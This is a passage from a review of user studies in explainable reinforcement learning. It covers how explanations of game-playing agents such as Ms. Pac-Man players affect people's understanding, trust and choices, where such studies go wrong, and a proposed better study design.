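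These pilot participants also support the premise, because a mistaken belief about how the agent worked led them to overrate it. The researchers noticed that people familiar with reinforcement learning or deep learning read the maps more easily. In the main study, participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research averaged 2.5 correct choices with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps, and 1.6 with the clips alone. These averages come from four and five people, so one different answer would change either average by at least 0.2.

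### Understanding without better choices

In 2023, Huber and colleagues showed every participant the same five still screens per agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the action the agent took in each. Only the explanation varied between groups. The control group of 30 saw nothing more. The other two groups could move a slider under each screen to turn it gradually into a counterfactual state. One group of 23 saw states made with the researchers' new method, and the other group of 28 saw states made with an older method, which more often failed to change the agent's action.

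Participants first named the objects that mattered most to each agent, for one point per agent. They then compared the agents in pairs, with the screens and their own earlier descriptions in front of them. This time they chose for two separate goals, getting more points and surviving longer. The agents had these averages over 50 games:

| Agent | Rewarded for | Points | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
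| Blue-ghost | Game score | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pill | Eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghosts | Every step without being caught | 944 | 6,490 |

The first two agents survive for almost the same time, so the researchers did not score that comparison. Five choices remained.

People who saw the new counterfactual states averaged 1.65 out of 3 on understanding, about twice the control group's 0.8 (p = 0.001). People who saw the older kind averaged 1.18. Neither group chose better agents than the control group did. For the new method, the one-sided test for an improvement gave p = 0.852, so these participants chose slightly worse than the control group, if anything. A study of this size could easily miss a small benefit, but this result makes a large one unlikely.

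### Did users know which strategy pays?

Huber and colleagues suggest that participants understood the strategies but did not know the game well enough to judge them. The fear-ghosts agent survives about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but ends up with less than half as many points, because it collects them at about one-twentieth of the rate. This contradicts the common assumption that an agent that survives longer will also collect more points.

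If this explanation is right, the total score hides a lot. Imagine a participant who understands all three agents perfectly but believes that survivors score more:

| Choice | Answer this participant gives | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: fear-ghosts or blue-ghost | Fear-ghosts | Yes |
| Survival: fear-ghosts or power pill | Fear-ghosts | Yes |
| Points: fear-ghosts or blue-ghost | Fear-ghosts | No |
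| Points: fear-ghosts or power pill | Fear-ghosts | No |
| Points: blue-ghost or power pill | Guesses | Half the time |

A participant who understands the agent perfectly but holds one false belief about the game would average 2.5 out of 5, the same as someone guessing on every question. The total score therefore can't distinguish between them.

The researchers could check this with their existing data by scoring the two goals separately. If this is right, people who saw the new counterfactual states should have done better than the control group on the survival questions, where knowing that an agent avoids ghosts is nearly enough to find the answer. They should have done no better, and perhaps worse, on the two points questions that involve the fear-ghosts agent.

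A new experiment could test the explanation more directly by teaching half the participants how players earn points, for example that eating four blue ghosts in succession is worth as much as eating 300 normal pills. Within each half, some people would see counterfactual states and others would not. If people lacked only knowledge of the game, the counterfactual states should improve choices about points only among those who had the lesson.

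If the states helped neither half, another explanation would look more likely, namely that they show what goal an agent pursues but not how well it achieves that goal. A viewer may correctly conclude that an agent hunts blue ghosts and still have no idea whether it usually catches them. The 2021 results fit this explanation fairly well. Those participants were not taught what earns reward either, but the ones who saw well-chosen clips without maps chose better. A clip shows an agent succeeding or failing in a way that an altered still image does not.

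### Predicting an agent and trusting it

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested whether understanding an agent leads to trusting it, using a prediction task and a questionnaire. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II. The researchers drew a graph of causes and effects in the game, such as more supply depots leading to more destroyed enemy units, and a program learned the strength of each connection while the agent trained. Participants could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. If they asked why it did not build barracks, the answer was that a supply depot was more desirable, given the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

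The study had 120 participants in four equal groups. All of them watched five 15-second clips, and all but the control group received explanations. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points, and answering "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Prediction score (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
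| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the causal explanations predicted significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those who learned only which variable the action would affect (p = 0.034). The control group scored barely above 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time.

Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. The group given causal explanations gave high ratings, but none of the differences between groups was significant. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

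The second suggestion reveals a problem with the study's hypothesis that better understanding *promotes* trust. Two years later, Miller, one of the co-authors, objected to this way of measuring trust. In this study too, the researchers did not compare the ratings with how well the agent played. The result therefore counts against the idea that understanding an agent makes people like it more, but has little bearing on Hoffman and colleagues' premise.

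Other studies have measured trust in something other than the agent. In *CausalXRL*, participants rated their confidence that the agents would act in line with the explanations at 4.38 out of 5, and the consistency of the explanations with the agents' strategies at 4.75. Both ratings concern the explanations, so a participant could accurately give top marks to an explanation of why an agent keeps losing.

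*The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, a project by Pierson at Washington State University, compared participants' trust with their performance on a wider range of questions. Pierson trained eight Ms. Pac-Man agents and adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to also collect data about their play. The 232 participants each answered questions about two of four agents, using a video summary, an explanation built from the data, or both. They predicted the agents' next moves, identified the regions that mattered to each agent and the risks it faced, and assessed its overall capabilities.

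The explanations built from data led to more correct answers, but Pierson found that people's reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with performance, and recommends measuring and calibrating the two separately. This is a reason not to treat trust ratings as a sign that an explanation works. It is weaker evidence about whether people who understand an agent trust it appropriately, because trust in an assessment is not the same as trust in the agent. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues (2024) also published a journal article on the same subject, *Comparing explanations in RL*.

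### The effect of seeing a crash

People also judge an agent by what happens to it, whether or not they understand why. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) studied this in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, using a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. Their 231 participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed at the end. The same policy drove the car in both versions.

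Participants then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They repeated the predictions after receiving an explanation of the whole policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a computer program. All four formats contained the same rules, which were the ones the car followed. Finally, participants rated their trust in the agent, how useful and easy to use it seemed, how they felt about using it and whether they would choose to use it.

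People who saw the decision tree got more predictions right than those who read either text (p < 0.001 for the simplified text and p < 0.01 for the other), but no format significantly changed trust.

Conversely, people who saw the crash in the opening video had a worse attitude towards using the agent (p < 0.05), although they predicted its behaviour no worse than the others. One analysis found that the video mattered a great deal for trust itself, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion.

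Both groups were judging the same policy, so their different attitudes could not both have been what its driving deserved, even though it is reasonable to think less of a car after seeing it crash. Before giving their ratings, everyone had read the policy's complete rules and used them to make four predictions. If people had based their attitudes on their understanding of those rules, the explanation should have brought the two groups together, but a difference remained.

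Tambwekar and Gombolay note that watching a simulation may not have made participants feel the consequences of relying on a self-driving car, which could explain why trust did not vary with the explanation. A passenger in a real car would have more reason to connect the rules with the risk of a crash. The study did not report how often this policy crashed, so it cannot show which of the two groups had the more appropriate attitude.

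### How well each link holds up

These studies most strongly support the link from explanations to mental models. Well-chosen clips, counterfactual states, causal explanations and decision trees all improved people's answers about an agent. The improvements depend on the test, as the differing results for description and prediction showed, but they are too consistent to dismiss.

Good explanations lead to satisfaction much less reliably. In the 2021 study by Huber and colleagues, people were more satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random ones after analysing the agents, but not after choosing between them. In the 2023 study, the control group understood the agents less well than the group given the older counterfactual states but was more satisfied, averaging 3.77 against 3.20 out of 5 (p = 0.004).

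The new counterfactual states, which helped most, did not please people either. Huber and colleagues report only that this group was not more satisfied than the control group, but their one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.996 after the first task and 0.967 after the second. Values this close to 1 mean the group was less satisfied. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images, and the researchers also suspect that interpreting the images took extra effort.

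Participants in the driving study rated the simplified text as more useful than the decision tree, although the tree helped them predict better. In the StarCraft II study, people with causal explanations predicted the agent better than the control group but did not rate the explanations as significantly more helpful for understanding (p = 0.497). *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a similar finding for AI systems that advise people on decisions, from a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which subjective ratings did not predict people's performance on decision tasks.

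Users therefore do not seem to need to be satisfied with an explanation to understand the agent. Satisfaction may still matter outside experiments, where users are not paid to read explanations they dislike.

The evidence that better mental models lead to appropriate trust is thin and mixed. The 2021 study is consistent with this link but does not isolate it. The 2023 study found no benefit, and it is the most direct test because the explanation changed understanding while the choice of moments stayed fixed. Madumal and colleagues and the driving study found no effect on trust ratings, but those ratings could not show whether trust was appropriate. The best evidence that good information leads to better reliance comes from Solomon and colleagues' test of delegation, but it did not check whether participants could describe the agent's strategy. They may have delegated well simply because they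 had seen the old and new agents' results side by side.

The last link, from mental models to better performance with the system, has been tested even less. None of the studies that measured understanding then had people work alongside the agent. If choosing correctly between agents counts as good performance, the 2023 result is evidence against this link too. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding reveal only users' opinions. They want researchers to observe how people use explanations, for example when debugging an agent or working with it as a team. Both tasks would test the last link directly.

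*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes a procedure in which people decide, see the AI system's recommendation and then decide again. How often they switch when the system disagrees shows how far they trust it over their own judgement. In a game, viewers could pick a move, see the agent's move and then choose again. To learn whether the trust was well placed, researchers would also have to check whether switching led to a better result.

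### Whether the same people understand and choose well

Higher average scores for both understanding and choice do not show that the people who understood more also chose better. Suppose four people watch random clips and all score 1 on both tasks, while four others watch better clips and average 2 on both. In the second group, two people might score 3 on both tasks and the other two 1 on both. Or two might score 3 for understanding and 1 for choice, while the other two do the reverse. The averages are the same, but the people who understood the agents better chose better in the first case and worse in the second.

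Equal averages can be just as misleading, because they can hide a real link between understanding and choice. In the 2023 study, people who understood more might have chosen better within every group, while the flawed images might have confused everyone who saw them just enough to cancel the benefit.

The correlation between participants' understanding scores and their choice scores is missing. Neither of Huber and colleagues' studies reports it, although both collected the two scores from every participant. Pierson comes closest among studies of reinforcement-learning agents, but uses reported trust in an assessment instead of correct choices. Qian and colleagues could correlate comprehension with their trust ratings, but that would show only whether people who could follow the decision tree trusted it more. Popowski and colleagues' comparison of description and prediction shows how informative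 a person-by-person analysis can be.

The correlation is likely to look small, because three choices measure a person's judgement only roughly. For example, suppose people's true chance of choosing correctly averages 70 per cent and varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Luck then accounts for almost three-quarters of the variation in their scores out of three. Even if understanding completely determined a person's true chance, its correlation with the score would be only about 0.5. If understanding had a correlation of 0.5 with the true chance, its correlation with the score would be about 0.25, and researchers would need roughly 120 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The 2021 study had about that many in all, so it might just be large enough. Researchers would have to compute the correlation within each group, because the clips raised both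 scores and this alone would create a correlation if the groups were combined.

A positive correlation could also arise because careful people do well at both tasks. Huber and colleagues have records of how participants watched the videos and when they had last played the game, so they could at least compare participants who were similar in these ways. For a clearer answer, researchers could run an experiment in which everyone sees the same clips but a random half are also told each agent's goal in a sentence or two. If understanding an agent's goal helps people decide whether to trust it, the half who were told should choose better.

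## How these studies go wrong and how to design a better one

Telling half the participants each agent's goal would achieve little if many of them never read it or used a chatbot to answer the questions. Most faults in these studies are ordinary ones like these, and the researchers have often documented them in their own papers.

### People who skip the videos

In their 2021 study, Huber and colleagues let participants skip videos, because forcing them to play every video to the end would have made someone who pressed play and looked away seem attentive. Participants gained a point each time they paused a video or watched one to the end, and lost a point for each video they never started. The researchers removed anyone who scored less than the number of videos in the task, which excluded five people from the description task and 11 from the agent comparison task. Checking the two tasks separately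 helped because some people had watched the first set of videos and ignored the second.

This rule can keep participants who skip a video. Someone who watches two of the three videos to the end, pauses twice and skips the third scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and stays in the study. It would be safer to require a minimum viewing time for every video and to ask about something in it, such as which corner Ms. Pac-Man ended up in.

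Excluding participants can also bias the comparison between groups. For their 2023 study, Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group, then removed those who wrote nonsense, finished much faster than average or never looked at the counterfactual states. The last criterion could not exclude anyone in the control group, which had no counterfactual states. The control group kept all 30 members, the group with the older counterfactual states kept 28, and the group with the new ones kept 23. The exclusions may therefore have removed the least careful participants from the new method's group but not from the control group.

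The remaining 23 averaged 1.65 points for understanding. If the seven missing people had all scored zero, the full group would have averaged 1.27, which is still above the control group's 0.8. So the new counterfactual states probably helped, but the benefit could be little more than half as large as it looks. Researchers can avoid this doubt by screening people before assigning them to groups. If they exclude anyone later, they should also report the results for everyone they assigned.

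Quizzes at the start catch only some careless participants. Towers and colleagues admitted anyone who got at least one of two introductory questions right. With four options per question, 44 per cent of people who guessed both answers would pass. The survey had no later attention checks, and Towers and colleagues would add some if they ran it again.

### Answers written by chatbots

A newer problem is that participants may use a language model to answer survey questions. Xu and Malkin (2026) measured this in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, using a survey about drones that they ran in July and August 2025 with 250 people on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two recruitment platforms. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the person copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using one. On the same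 five-minute survey, they suspected 8 per cent of people on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

These are suspicions, and some of the people who admitted it may have been clicking at random. Either way, their answers would be useless for studying mental models. Huber and colleagues recruited participants for both of their studies on Mechanical Turk. The 2021 study predates ChatGPT, but anyone repeating it there now would face a serious problem.

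Suppose a better explanation raises scores by one point among people who do the task themselves but does not affect answers from a chatbot that never sees the clips. If 84 per cent of the answers come from the chatbot, the average difference between groups shrinks to 0.16 points. Detecting it would take almost 40 times as many participants, assuming scores vary as much as before. With 8 per cent chatbot answers, it would take about 18 per cent more participants.

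The familiar check of removing the fastest participants would miss suspected chatbot users, who if anything took longer over the survey than other people. Comprehension questions still helped, since 67 per cent of suspected users answered one correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the rest. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people may have used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the others themselves, but they did not test this.

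The suspicious answers to one open question were also longer (a median of 31 words against 12) and mentioned four themes instead of one. A chatbot can use the rules of Ms. Pac-Man to list four plausible strategies without seeing a clip, and some of them will earn points under a rubric that adds points for correct ideas.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but produced many worthless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, but suspected four of another 50 who had not been asked. If the request had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in nine. Still, asking is easy, and researchers can also record keystrokes and pasting with participants' consent.

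Live sessions make it hard for participants to use a chatbot unnoticed. *CausalXRL* held its sessions over Zoom and had participants talk through their reasoning while they watched the game. This approach is slower, though, and few teams could use it with hundreds of people.

### The choice of screens

Researchers who test a way of explaining decisions also have to choose which decisions to explain. In the 2021 study, this choice mattered more than the explanation. Better clips clearly improved the object scores and adding saliency maps did not, although Huber and colleagues had predicted that the maps would help people describe the agents more than well-chosen clips would.

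If a study shows one explanation on interesting screens and another on dull ones, any difference it finds may come only from the screens. Huber and colleagues point out that Anderson and colleagues picked meaningful states by hand for the tank game. The comparison between groups was fair because everyone saw the same decisions, but the displays might have helped less on ordinary decisions. In 2023, Huber and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to pick the screens, so that nobody could choose ones that favoured the new method.

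Five screens per agent is a small sample of its play. In 2021 the researchers made ten sets of random clips but only one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV set, taken from one recording. Another recording might have produced more or less revealing clips. Towers and colleagues spread their questions over 80 combinations of screen and goal for each explanation, so their result depends much less on any one screen.

Participants must not be able to read the answer off the screen. In 2021, Huber and colleagues masked the game score in the videos, but the agents still received the whole screen, so the score could affect how they played. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, played worse when the displayed score was changed at random. Someone watching that agent with the score hidden could not see part of what it was responding to.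 In 2023, Huber and colleagues solved both problems by cropping the score and the life counter out of the agents' input too.

### One game and imperfect agents

Much of the evidence comes from Ms. Pac-Man, where people already know what a good player does. Qian and colleagues limited their user study to this game and one kind of interpretable model to keep it simple for participants. A result from one game may depend on its rules, familiar characters or visible goals.

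Weak agents can also mislead viewers who reason well. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly. If an agent that is supposed to eat pills wanders past them, a viewer may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it has a different goal. Towers and colleagues suggest training agents for 200 million steps instead of 10 million. Researchers could also show full recordings to expert players first and drop any agent whose goal the experts cannot identify.

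Testing better agents in the same game would not show whether the results apply in hospitals or on roads. Gyevnar and Towers accept toy environments as a first step but want the field to move to tasks closer to real use. Until then, adding a second game with different rules is an easy way to check whether a result holds beyond the first.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can give people a false belief about the agent. Atrey and colleagues tested this with Breakout, in which players often knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces behind them. A saliency map lit up at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle, the bright patch did not move with the tunnel. The map depended on the tunnel's position, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels in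 general.

In saliency maps for the game Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed to light up more. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial link between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference. Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 90 papers and found that 46 claims about agents rested on saliency maps. Researchers had backed up only three of these claims with further experiments.

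The counterfactual states in the 2023 study had a similar fault. Participants read a caption above each altered screen that gave the action the agent would now take. If the screens in the study were typical of those in the researchers' computer tests, about half of the new method's captions were false, as were most of the older method's.

People who saw the older images scored higher on understanding than the control group, although Huber and colleagues had expected the images to mislead them. The images may have drawn attention to the right objects even when the captions were wrong. The result also means that people can score well on a test of which objects matter after seeing an explanation that is mostly false about what the agent would do.

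Researchers should check explanations before showing them to anyone. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides automatic tests for explanations that rank the parts of an agent's input by importance. One test hides the parts marked as important, which should change the agent's action, and another hides the unimportant parts, which should leave the action unchanged. A third makes small changes to the input and checks that the explanation stays much the same.

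However, hiding part of a screen can produce an image that never occurs in the game, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to it may mean little. Changing the game itself, by moving a ghost or a wall, avoids this problem. Researchers can also show the altered screens to participants in the user study. A viewer who believes that the Breakout agent aims at every tunnel might predict its moves well on ordinary screens but badly on mirrored ones.

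### Tests that stand in for real use

People's ratings of their own understanding of an agent are easy to collect, but they don't reliably show how well people understand it. Gyevnar and Towers add that these ratings may depend on who takes part and how researchers word the questions. They still want researchers to collect them, because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike, and because a user who is confident in a false belief is worse off than an unsure one.

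Replacing ratings with a test does not solve the problem if the test differs too much from what users need to do. A *proxy task* stands in for real use. For example, users might predict an AI system's answer instead of making a decision with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that success on a proxy task may not carry over to real use. In the 2023 Ms. Pac-Man study, the explanation that helped people name the agents' priorities did not help them choose an agent.

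Gyevnar and Towers sort objective tests by whether the explanation is meant to help developers debug agents or help other users work alongside them.

| Purpose | What researchers measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the next action | Often easy to guess, and says little about long games |
| Debugging | Picking the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents with different rewards |
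| Debugging | Predicting the next sub-goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Finding a change that would alter the action | The smallest such change is expensive to verify |
| Teamwork | The team's score on a task | The team may do well without an explanation |
| Teamwork | How often team members get in each other's way | Hard to measure |

The choice of test also limits which explanations researchers can study. If participants have to predict the next action, the explanation cannot state it, even though a real user might want to be told. Gyevnar and Towers recommend always including a group with no explanation, to show how many answers people can guess.

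Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning include no user study. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found user studies in 12 of 49 papers. A later version by Milani and colleagues, which Towers and colleagues cite, found them in 16 of 74, and Saulières counts them in 55 of 238. The share has stayed between 22 and 25 per cent while the field has grown.

### Percentages on different scales

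Without a shared test, researchers are tempted to compare scores from different tests. In their 2023 paper, Huber and colleagues compare the 50 per cent score for their counterfactual states with the 37 per cent from their earlier study and the 60 per cent for reward decomposition in Septon and colleagues' study. They conclude that their method comes within ten percentage points of reward decomposition, even though it also works on agents not built to be explained.

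But the three percentages come from different tests. Guessing would give 33 per cent in Septon and colleagues' test. In the 2023 study, picking one object at random would be right 17 per cent of the time, and picking two would be right 7 per cent of the time. The published average of 1.65 out of 3 is 55 per cent, not 50.

One way to allow for guessing is to calculate how far people got from the guessing score towards a perfect one:

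(score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

After correcting for guessing, reward decomposition scores (60 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 40 per cent. The counterfactual states score 46 or 52 per cent, depending on whether a guesser is assumed to pick one object or two. The correction therefore reverses their order.

The corrected figures cannot be used to rank the methods either, because the studies also differed in their agents, questions and participants. Ranking them requires a study that asks comparable people the same questions about the same agents, as Towers and colleagues did with four kinds of explanation.

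### Too few questions

Towers and colleagues asked four questions per explanation, and would ask up to 12 if they ran the study again. If a participant has a 50% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of their score due to luck is 25 percentage points with four questions and 14 with 12.

In their results, 11 of the 100 participants got all four questions right with the video from training, and nine got none. Even if everyone had been equally good, luck would have produced roughly three-quarters of the variation in scores, so the spread overstates how much participants differed in understanding.

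Adding participants makes a group's average more precise but does not make any one person's score more reliable. Researchers who want to know whether the people who understand an agent are also the ones who use it well therefore need to ask each person more questions, as well as recruit more people.

### Too few people

To choose a sample size, researchers first decide how small an effect they want to be able to detect. They usually express it as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect with an ordinary two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about:

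n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

| Effect size d | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 98 |
| 0.3 | 175 |

For their 2023 study, Huber and colleagues assumed an effect size (d) of 0.7, which required 28 people per group with one-tailed tests. They call this effect medium, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It was also larger than the effect they had found on a similar task in their 2021 study, where better clips raised the number of correct choices between agents by 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.75, so d was about 0.6. After exclusions, the 2023 comparison between 30 and 23 people had little more than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.5.

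Suppose a researcher wants to detect an improvement of 0.3 correct choices out of three, with the same standard deviation of 0.75. Then d is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4, and each group needs 98 people. If about 15 per cent of recruits will fail the checks, the researcher should recruit 98 / 0.85, rounded up to 116, per group.

### Tests that look in one direction

A one-tailed test can detect a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. In 2023, Huber and colleagues predicted that the control group would understand the agents better than the group with the older counterfactual states. The opposite happened, and the test gave p = 0.953.

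If the researchers had predicted the result they got, a one-tailed test on the same data would have given a p-value of about 0.05. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.09. They still conclude that even the older counterfactual states improved understanding, which their test could not establish. Publishing their plan in advance did not prevent this problem, because the plan ignored one of the possible outcomes. Two-tailed tests need about 27 per cent more participants than one-tailed tests, but they can detect harm as well as benefit, which is useful when explanations may mislead people.

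The opposite temptation is to treat results that just miss significance as evidence of an effect. In the 2021 study, Huber and colleagues call p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 "marginally significant". Two of their nine tests of saliency maps fell in that range, with p-values of 0.062 for choosing agents and 0.088 for describing them. If the maps had no effect and the tests were independent, at least two of the nine p-values would fall below 0.1 about 23 per cent of the time.

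Huber and colleagues note that Anderson and colleagues found a similar p-value for saliency maps, 0.086. Two weak results in the same direction are somewhat better evidence than one, but similar p-values do not show that the effects were of similar size. The results are a good reason to run a larger study with that comparison as its main test. Researchers who want to report many comparisons can adjust for how many they make, as Xu and Malkin did.

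### Judging explanations by the bugs they help fix

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a test much closer to a developer's work. They plan to break agents on purpose, give each one to a developer along with an explanation method, and measure how well the repaired agent performs. They published the design in August 2026, before running a pilot, so there are no results yet.

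One planned bug changes the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.3 in a grid with large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1. When a small treasure is one step away and a large one is four steps away, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes the large one, which is worth 10 × 0.99³, or 9.7, after discounting. With γ = 0.3, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.3³, or 0.27, which is less than 1, so the agent takes the small one. A display of expected rewards might reveal this quickly, while a saliency map might show only that the agent reacts to treasure.

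The score for a repair is:

(repaired performance − broken performance) / (original performance − broken performance)

If an agent earned 100 points before the researchers broke it, 20 afterwards and 70 after the repair, the repair recovered 50 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.63. Some developers also attempt the repair without any explanation. If they reach 60 points, their score is 0.5, and the researchers credit the explanation only with the difference of 0.13. Other developers receive a plain description of the bug, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding it and how much in fixing it.

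Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by pointing to something true about the agent that did not cause the failure. The measure can detect this because it compares each repair with one made without help.

However, the "developer" is a language model. This makes the test easy to repeat, and such models now do a good deal of real debugging, but the test cannot show what people come to believe. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help the model is unlikely to help a person. This is doubtful for video clips and saliency maps, which researchers designed for people to look at. Rachum and colleagues plan to check the model's results against those of about 12 people with programming experience.

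Some evidence already suggests that explanations help people spot a fault. In a 2021 study cited by Rachum and colleagues, Olson and colleagues hid the player's ship from an agent playing Space Invaders. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they saw counterfactual states. But the participants did not have to repair the agent or decide when to rely on it.

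### A design that measures all three

A better study would measure what each participant understands about an agent, how often they expect it to succeed, and whether they rely on it when they should. The following design does this with Ms. Pac-Man.

The researchers train agents with two different goals and stop training some of them early, so that each goal has a strong agent and a weak one. They define success as earning 1,000 points from a given starting screen without losing a life. They run each agent 1,000 times from every starting screen in the study, which gives its success rate to within about 3 percentage points.

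Three groups watch the same clips, drawn from several recordings. One group sees only the clips, one also gets the explanation under test, and one also reads a sentence stating the agent's goal. Each participant goes through these steps:

1. They learn the rules and how players earn most of their points, watch a practice clip and answer a question about it. The researchers assign only those who pass to a group.
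2. They watch clips of an agent.
3. They describe its strategy and say when it would lose a life that a careful player would keep.
4. They predict its move on 12 new screens. On four of these, the researchers have moved an object so that a likely false belief leads to the wrong answer.
5. They estimate how many of 100 attempts the agent would complete successfully from screens with a power pill left, and how many from screens without one.
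6. For each of 12 starting screens, they either let the agent play for a bonus or enter a draw with a stated chance of winning the same bonus. The researchers carry out every choice and pay accordingly.

Participants then repeat steps 2 to 6 with a second agent, so that everyone judges one strong and one weak agent. Half of them do steps 5 and 6 before steps 3 and 4, which shows whether describing an agent changes how people rely on it.

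The draw replaces the usual option of playing oneself. People differ in skill and in confidence in their skill, so when they can play themselves, it is hard to say who should have taken over. A draw with a 60 per cent chance of winning has the same value for everyone. Using a draw makes the choice less realistic, but a smaller follow-up could let people take over the controls.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts when there is a power pill left and 40 per cent when there isn't, and half the starting screens have a power pill.

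| What the participant chooses | Chance of winning the bonus |
|---|---|
| The agent with a power pill left, otherwise the draw | 70% |
| Always the agent | 60% |
| Always the draw | 60% |
| The draw with a power pill left, otherwise the agent | 50% |

Someone who knows only that the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time has an accurate estimate of its overall ability, but cannot expect to predict individual outcomes correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. To reach 70 per cent, they also need to know where the agent fails.

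The researchers score users' descriptions against the agent's measured behaviour instead of its reward function. *BXRL* suggests defining each behaviour as a number calculated from the agent's policy. For "avoids ghosts", this could be the average probability that the agent turns away, over a fixed set of screens with a ghost nearby. Coders can then check a claim that earlier rubrics left open to dispute.

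Before collecting data, the researchers publish their main comparison, between the average chance of winning the bonus with the explanation and with clips alone. They use a two-tailed test and report the result for everyone they assigned. To detect an effect of 0.4, they need 98 people in each group and should recruit 116 per group to allow for losses. The remaining 294 or so people give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.16 between understanding and reliance within the groups.

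If people who read the agent's goal predict its moves better than people who saw only clips, but win no more bonuses, then knowing the goal is not enough for people to rely on the agent well. If the people in each group who describe the agents best also win the most, but reading the goal makes no difference, the likelier explanation is that careful people do well at both tasks.
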